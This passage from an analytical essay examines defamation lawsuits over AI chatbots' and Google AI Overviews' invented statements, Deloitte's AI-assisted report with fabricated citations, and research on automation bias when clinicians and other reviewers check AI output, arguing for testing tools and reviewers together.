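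Walters also argued that it was negligent to release a system known to invent facts. Cason replied that such a rule would make a developer liable for every mistake, "no matter the care it took". Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently. OpenAI's expert gave undisputed testimony that the company led the industry in reducing errors.

Evidence of care therefore helped OpenAI, but it concerned the company's general efforts, and nobody challenged it. Goldman points out on his blog that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which a court judges it. A better-prepared claimant could have hired an expert to give the model 200 links it could not open and count how often it invented a summary. If it did so 30 times, and a simple change would have made it decline instead, the claimant could have accused OpenAI of neglecting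 a specific precaution.

The case did not test what happens when a developer leaves a known error in place, because Walters had never asked for a correction. The ABA Journal reported that this also ruled out punitive damages, and that Walters conceded he had suffered no loss. His lawyer said they were considering their options, but the ruling appears to stand. Tedone's *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (July 2026) still treated the case as an important early attempt to apply defamation law to generative AI.

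### Wolf River's invented lawsuit

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has a stronger case. In September 2024 its staff found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above some search results, contained a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. He had sued several other solar companies in 2022 but never Wolf River, which the software seems to have added to the list.

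Wolf River Electric's complaint, *LTL LED, LLC vs. Google LLC* (2025), reproduces several versions of the accusation. A search for "wolf river electric lawsuit" produced one text that described the lawsuit as current and another that dated it to 2022. A search that added "Minnesota settlement" produced a third, which listed Wolf River among solar lenders, although it does not lend money. All three made the same accusation with different details, which suggests a persistent fault that Google could have found by running a few searches. However, a claimant naturally attaches the damaging results, so the complaint doesn't show how often the same searches produced no accusation.

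The first summary cited four sources. According to the complaint, none of them reported that the attorney general was suing Wolf River, and his announcement named ten parties but not Wolf River. Google could test for this kind of error at scale by collecting summaries that contain accusations against named businesses and checking whether any cited page contains the same accusation. Good results would help Google show reasonable care, though a jury could still ask why this error got through. Wolf River also alleges that the false statement was still online when the company sued in March 2025, six months after its staff found it. The delay would count against Google if it knew about the statement.

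Unlike Walters, Wolf River appears to be a private figure and has evidence of losses, including a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading about the supposed lawsuit. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated total damages at $110 million to $210 million. No court has ruled on the merits. Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed a 30-day deadline, and in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to state court (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026)).

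### When the company already knows

Two other lawsuits against Google depend on whether it ignored complaints. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools made about him between August and October 2025, including that he had a criminal record and had shot a man. He says they are all false, and Google has not argued otherwise. He had written to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August, before the tools made any of these statements. Volokh had suggested in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) that continuing to publish after such notice might be enough to show actual malice.

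In July 2026 a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss the case, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Under her opinion, ignored warnings could support a finding of actual malice, but Starbuck will have to prove that the right people at Google knew the statements were false. The judge had not seen his letters and, as required at that stage, assumed in his favour that they might have identified the same statements. Instability in its tools' output could help Google. If the tools invented a shooting in October, an August letter about a different accusation would be weaker evidence that anyone at Google knew the new one was false.

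James Keene, whose story inspired the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google for defamation over AI Overviews that he says falsely described him as serving a life sentence. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes his claims that the error appeared in May 2025, that he complained within days, that Google privately apologised, and that another overview repeated the error in June 2026. If his account is right, it is hard for Google to argue that it didn't know about the error. A federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed in September, and Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October.

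A developer could respond to a complaint like Keene's by adding it to a permanent set of tests, searching for his name in twenty different ways after every update and recording the results. A record of quick repairs and repeated checks would be good evidence against recklessness, even if the error eventually returned. However, failed checks that nobody acted on would be very damaging, so developers may worry that testing creates evidence against them. US law adds to this worry in public-figure cases because courts do not treat a mere failure to investigate as actual malice, although deliberately avoiding the truth can qualify. The negligence standard for private claimants gives developers a better reason to test.

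### The Munich injunction

In Germany a claimant can get an injunction against a false statement without proving fault. Two publishing companies sought such an injunction against Google over its AI Overviews. On 20 January 2026, a search for one company's name and the German word for "fraud scheme" returned an overview describing disreputable practices such as subscription traps and bills for services nobody had ordered. A search six days later gave a similar answer. The companies sent Google a legal warning on 2 February and resubmitted it through Google's online form, but a third search on 10 February returned much the same claims.

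On 28 May the Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop making the false claims about the publishers or face fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The judgment's headnotes, written by editors and not the court, describe AI Overviews as Google's own content, to which the legal protections for hosting services and search engines do not apply. One reason, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, is that some of the claims, such as links to other named companies, appeared on none of the cited pages, so the publishers had no other author to sue.

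Google told Connor, a reporter for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, that the "vast majority" of its AI Overviews are accurate. Proof of this would not have defeated the injunction, because the court had to decide only whether these statements were unlawful and whether Google was responsible for them. Testing is more useful to Google once the injunction is in place, because German courts fine a party for a breach only if it was at fault. Google would therefore want records showing that it had searched for the banned claims in many wordings and fixed what it found.

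The Munich ruling is preliminary, and Google said it would appeal. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court had accepted that Google could be liable for false overviews, but found that the overview in that case was not false when read in full. The law firm SKW Schwarz compares the Munich ruling with another German decision that took a different approach, so German law is still unsettled.

### Proving an answer that does not come back

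Unlike a newspaper article, a chatbot's answer may change when a court tries to check it. Suppose a chatbot falsely accuses a builder of fraud in 5% of conversations. If the court repeats the builder's question 20 times, there is a 36% chance that the accusation never appears. It would take 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. So a few runs without the accusation don't show that the builder's screenshot of it is fake. If the developer has since updated the model, even a thousand such runs are little evidence of what it told people before.

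Repeated sampling can also help estimate how many people saw the accusation. If it appears in 3 of 60 runs, the estimated rate is 5%, with a range of roughly 1% to 14%. If the developer's logs show that 4,000 people asked about the builder, about 200 probably saw it, though the number could be from 40 to 560. The estimate is reliable only if the builder's test questions resemble the ones people really asked and the system stayed the same throughout. Stored copies of the answers would be much better evidence, but normally only the developer has them.

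Starbuck's case shows how hard it can be to establish who received an AI's false statements without logs. He alleges that output from Google's AI put the number of users who received false statements about him at 2,843,917. Google objects that he can't call the AI unreliable and then rely on its output. The judge accepted the number for now because it was possible, but it may well be made up too, since a language model usually can't see records of other people's conversations. The judge also noted that Starbuck may later have difficulty proving who received the statements.

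Logs could also help Google. It told the court that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate, as Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters, and a record of his questions would show whether he had. Claimants can protect themselves by asking short, neutral questions and saving the whole conversation with its date. In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a copyright case against OpenAI, Munich Regional Court I accepted outputs from simple prompts as proof that a model had memorised particular texts. The three dated searches in the publishers' case were similarly useful because they showed that the claims had recurred over three weeks.

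If a developer kept every answer, its logs would also hold millions of people's private questions. The developer could reduce this privacy risk by storing answers only for a short time and preserving the relevant ones as soon as somebody complains.

### Are warnings enough?

Developers argue that they can't check every answer in advance and that users know AI makes mistakes. OpenAI's terms require users to evaluate output for accuracy. The think tank AEI argues that the *Walters* ruling encourages companies to be open about their products' faults. In January 2026 Google similarly argued against Keene that, given its disclaimers, ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact (Mealey's' *Google* (2026)).

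Claimants reply that the warning does not reach the person harmed, because it is addressed to the reader. A homeowner choosing between solar contractors loses nothing by avoiding the one that is supposedly being sued, so they have little reason to check. A general warning appears beside both true and false answers, so it doesn't help anyone tell them apart. The Munich judges held that an overview reads as a complete answer and that readers had no particular reason to doubt it. Tedone suggests that the assumption in *Walters*, that a reasonable user would not take the output as fact, may become harder to defend as people rely on AI in everyday and professional decisions.

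The claimants have the better argument about search summaries, while the developers' argument is strongest for an experienced user like Riehl. Google could test part of this dispute by showing the Wolf River summary to 500 people with its usual warning and to another 500 without it, then asking both groups whether the attorney general had sued Wolf River. If 70% said yes without the warning and 68% said yes with it, the warning would be a poor defence.

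### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Unchecked text can also mislead a government. In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a report by the consultancy Deloitte on the computer system that helps to penalise welfare recipients who miss appointments or other obligations. The report had cost about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment, like the briefs for which judges have punished lawyers.

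Deloitte issued a corrected version in October and repaid the last instalment of its fee. It removed 14 of the original 141 references and disclosed in the new version that it had used GPT-4o. If all 14 were invented, an official who looked up 20 of the original references at random would have had about a 90% chance of finding at least one invented reference.

The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. But Rudge noticed that Deloitte had replaced some single invented references with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had not rested on any particular source. His inference is reasonable, though it doesn't show that the claims were wrong. Deloitte's Canadian firm faced similar criticism in November 2025, when journalists found nonexistent research cited in a health workforce plan that had cost Newfoundland and Labrador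 nearly C$1.6 million. The firm stood by its recommendations and said it had used AI for only a small number of citations.

No AI law required Deloitte to test the model, and the refund was a matter between the firm and its client. Checking the references would not have covered everything the model did. Deloitte disclosed that it had also used GPT-4o to help fill "traceability and documentation gaps", which concerned how the welfare system's code matched its requirements. An error there could affect the report's findings. Deloitte could have tested that step by running the same code and documents through the model several times. An engineer could then have examined every match that changed between runs and a sample of those that did not, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

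## Does human review replace testing?

Many rules rely on human review more than on tests of the tool. Examples include the FDA's independent-review criterion for medical software, California's exemption for decisions that a person properly considers, lawyers' duty to check what they file, and Colorado's limited right to human review. These rules depend on the reviewer noticing when the tool is wrong, and researchers have measured how often reviewers notice.

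### The case for a reviewer

A reviewer often has information that the tool lacks. A doctor can see that a patient is grey and sweating, and a loan officer may know that the applicant's employer closed last week. A test covers only situations its designers thought of, but a reviewer may also notice unexpected problems, such as half the notes belonging to another patient with the same name. Reviewers also have a reason to take care, because courts and licensing boards can hold them responsible. The American Medical Association (AMA) told a US Senate committee that physicians' expertise in checking AI output "cannot be substituted".

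Requiring review also spares legislators from choosing a maximum error rate, which they would have to defend.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The main argument against relying on human review is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The FDA supports its concern about this bias with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* points out, but much better evidence now exists.

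Between June and August 2025, researchers gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, this group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases with the planted errors and 90.5% without them.

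Those averages include the three cases where both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians given advice with planted errors diagnosed the other three correctly only about 62% of the time. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone. Half the recommendations contained errors, far more than a hospital would tolerate, which may have made the physicians more suspicious than they would be of a tool that is usually right. The trial's registry entry on Veeva lists fatigue among the conditions that encourage uncritical acceptance, but a 75-minute session can't reproduce the fatigue of a long shift.

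In an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to let trust build up, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

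The effect was smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to the AI's side 67 times. They corrected their own mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct judgment in 38, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper reports a 7% rate of automation bias (38 out of 560), but the 560 include assessments where the AI was right, so the experts must have followed more than 7% of the wrong advice. Time pressure did not make them follow wrong advice more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

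### Good advice that people ignore

AI advice can also help a great deal. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, while wrong advice pushed accuracy below the level people reached alone. (The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold.)

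People often fail to take the help AI offers. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 physicians access to a language model and found no significant improvement in their reasoning. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who used conventional resources. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials of an identification task, and members of the public did so in 9%. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice.

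Some evidence also suggests that professionals resist bad advice better in their own work than in experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers who had no stake in the task. The four that found no automation bias all tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which software could not tell the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's material from the notes of doctors who didn't. This suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot. But the material contained no planted errors, so the trial doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught any.

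The design of the review matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions on an annotation task and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Loan officers are therefore likely to agree often with their software's suggestions if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing requires a written justification.

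### How many errors get through

Suppose a tool errs on 5% of cases and reviewers catch 60% of the errors. In 10,000 cases, the tool makes 500 errors and the reviewers correct 300, so 200 people (2%) still get the wrong decision.

Reviewers can also overturn correct outputs. The error rate after review is p(1 − c) + (1 − p)w, where p is the tool's error rate, c is the share of errors that reviewers catch and w is the share of correct outputs that they overturn.

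| Situation | Tool's error rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Wrong decisions per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5% | 60% | 0% | 200 |
| Tired or hurried reviewers | 5% | 30% | 0% | 350 |
| Reviewers who intervene too much | 5% | 60% | 1% | 295 |
| New version with fewer but more plausible errors | 3% | 20% | 0% | 240 |
| Tool improved after testing | 2% | 60% | 0% | 80 |

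In the fourth row, the new version is more accurate than the old, but more wrong decisions get past reviewers because its remaining errors are harder to spot. A developer that tested only the tool would report an improvement. The last row shows that testing is worth doing even when reviewers are good, because it leaves them fewer errors to catch.

Neither the FDA's criterion nor California's exemption sets a minimum value for c. The value of c may also fall over time if people who rely on AI get out of practice. *AMA Survey* (Pennic, 2026) reports that more than 80% of surveyed physicians used AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023, and that 88% were concerned about losing skills.

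### One output at a time

Instability is especially hard for reviewers to detect, because each sees only one output. Suppose a tool recommends a scan on 70% of runs and waiting on the other 30%. One doctor approves a recommendation to scan, and another, with an almost identical patient, approves a recommendation to wait. Neither has made an obvious mistake, but chance has decided which patient gets the scan. The hospital's records would show that its doctors agreed with the tool both times, which looks like evidence that the tool works well.

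Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, studied patients who tell their story in a way that favours a diagnosis they already have in mind, which can steer the model. A doctor who reads only the model's conclusion can't tell whether a neutral account would have led to a different one.

A reviewer is even less likely to notice something missing. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from omission errors, in which a clinician fails to act because the AI did not prompt them to. If an AI summary leaves out a drug allergy on one run in twenty, a doctor who gets that version sees nothing on the page to suggest that the allergy is missing.

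Asking reviewers whether the tool misled them would not help much. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students could not reliably tell whether an AI's influence on their reasoning had been helpful or harmful.

People are inconsistent too, as Wang and Wang found with financial texts. Defenders of human review can fairly cite this as a reason not to expect perfect stability from a tool, but it also means that a reviewer may add variation instead of removing it.

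Software can give reviewers some sign of the answers they didn't see. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light and numerical rating for each recommendation. The numerical rating averaged ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those without.

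The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark score. If all three rating models make the same mistake, a green light would make a wrong answer more persuasive. A light based on repeated runs of the same tool would warn of instability more directly, but it wouldn't catch a mistake the tool makes every time.

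*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025) found that withholding an AI's uncertain answers from clinicians reduced the harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, or missed cases.

### Developer or clinician?

It seems unfair to hold reviewers responsible for kinds of error they can't see. Medical groups made this point in October 2026 in response to the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI devices, which had drawn more than 500 comments according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for their tools' safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. ATA Action, a telemedicine group, also called for manufacturers to be held accountable, according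 to Pennic (2026) in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*.

The American Hospital Association (2025) had made a similar case the year before, asking for standards that would apply to vendors and developers after a device goes into use. According to MedTech Dive, the association warned that some hospitals, particularly rural ones, may lack the staff to monitor AI. In the same set of comments, the device makers' group AdvaMed opposed new monitoring requirements, arguing that existing quality rules were robust and that duplicating them could harm patients.

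The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), whose members license US physicians, put responsibility on the clinician in a 2024 report. JD Supra quotes its view that "the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI". Part of the reason may be that, as FSMB (2024) acknowledges, the boards have little power to regulate AI tools directly, but they alone have explicit authority over physicians who use them. According to Law360, the report also says clinicians must be able to justify following or rejecting AI advice. The boards may change their position, since FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) describes a group set up in May to draft new recommendations.

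The AMA wants physicians to make the final decisions without bearing all the liability. In June 2026, its delegates adopted policies supporting AI as an assistive tool under physician oversight. In comments on federal AI policy, the AMA also asked for limits on physicians' liability for AI errors. Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025) describes physicians as in a "no-win" position, accountable for decisions they may not fully understand.

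The two demands are compatible if whoever is able to find an error is responsible for it. A developer should answer for a recommendation that changes between identical runs, because it can run the same case 1,000 times. If a patient has just said that a drug causes a rash, the doctor who sees the patient should answer for approving it. Relieving clinicians of all responsibility could make review worse, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability. Making clinicians responsible for every error would give developers less reason to do the testing that only they can easily do.

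Both the developer and the human reviewer can miss some errors. If a tool misreads one hospital's abbreviations, the developer may never have seen those abbreviations, and a busy doctor may miss the mistake. The hospital is best placed to test for this, but a small one may not have anyone to do it.

### Testing the person and the tool together

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the agency to consider the presence and qualifications of any human reviewer when it rates a device's risk. Qualifications are a poor substitute for measuring how reviewers perform with the AI. Even the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study got over half the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The Chamber also asks for examples of when shadow deployment would provide enough evidence, but staff don't see the AI's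 output during shadow deployment, so it can't show how they would respond to it.

A joint test has to show real output to real reviewers. Testers could randomly divide clinicians into three groups, one without the tool, one with its ordinary output and one with output containing planted errors. Comparison with the first group would show whether the tool helps, which the 2025 trial couldn't establish. For places with few doctors, ATA Action wants the FDA to compare the tool with the care patients would realistically get, which may be a wait of months or no care. In those places, there may also be no clinician available to review the tool's output, and so no reviewer to test.

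Testing human review mainly takes clinicians' time. To measure a catch rate of about 60% to within ten percentage points, a tester needs roughly 92 planted errors. At the 2025 trial's pace of 12.5 minutes a case, this takes about 38 hours if half the cases contain errors. If one case in ten does, which would be more realistic, the test needs 920 cases and about 190 hours. The actual time needed is higher, because several answers from the same clinician provide less information than answers from different people. Running the same 920 cases through the tool alone requires no clinician until the results are marked.

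Joint tests are also slow. DecenTrialz's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* lists the traffic-light trial as a 28-week project at one site, long enough for a supplier to replace the model. A developer could repeat the quicker test of the tool alone after every update, and the joint test only when the interface or the kind of error changes.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* argues that language models can write realistic cases cheaply enough for hospitals to run large simulations. Its breast imaging experiment was small and used written findings instead of images, so it doesn't show how radiologists would perform when reading scans.

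A lender or hospital could also plant occasional errors in everyday work, provided the software reveals each one before anyone acts on it. Airport security services similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans and record whether screeners notice. This measures vigilance when real errors are rare and staff are tired. The exercise would take up some staff time and might reduce goodwill, and the software would have to withdraw the planted errors very reliably.
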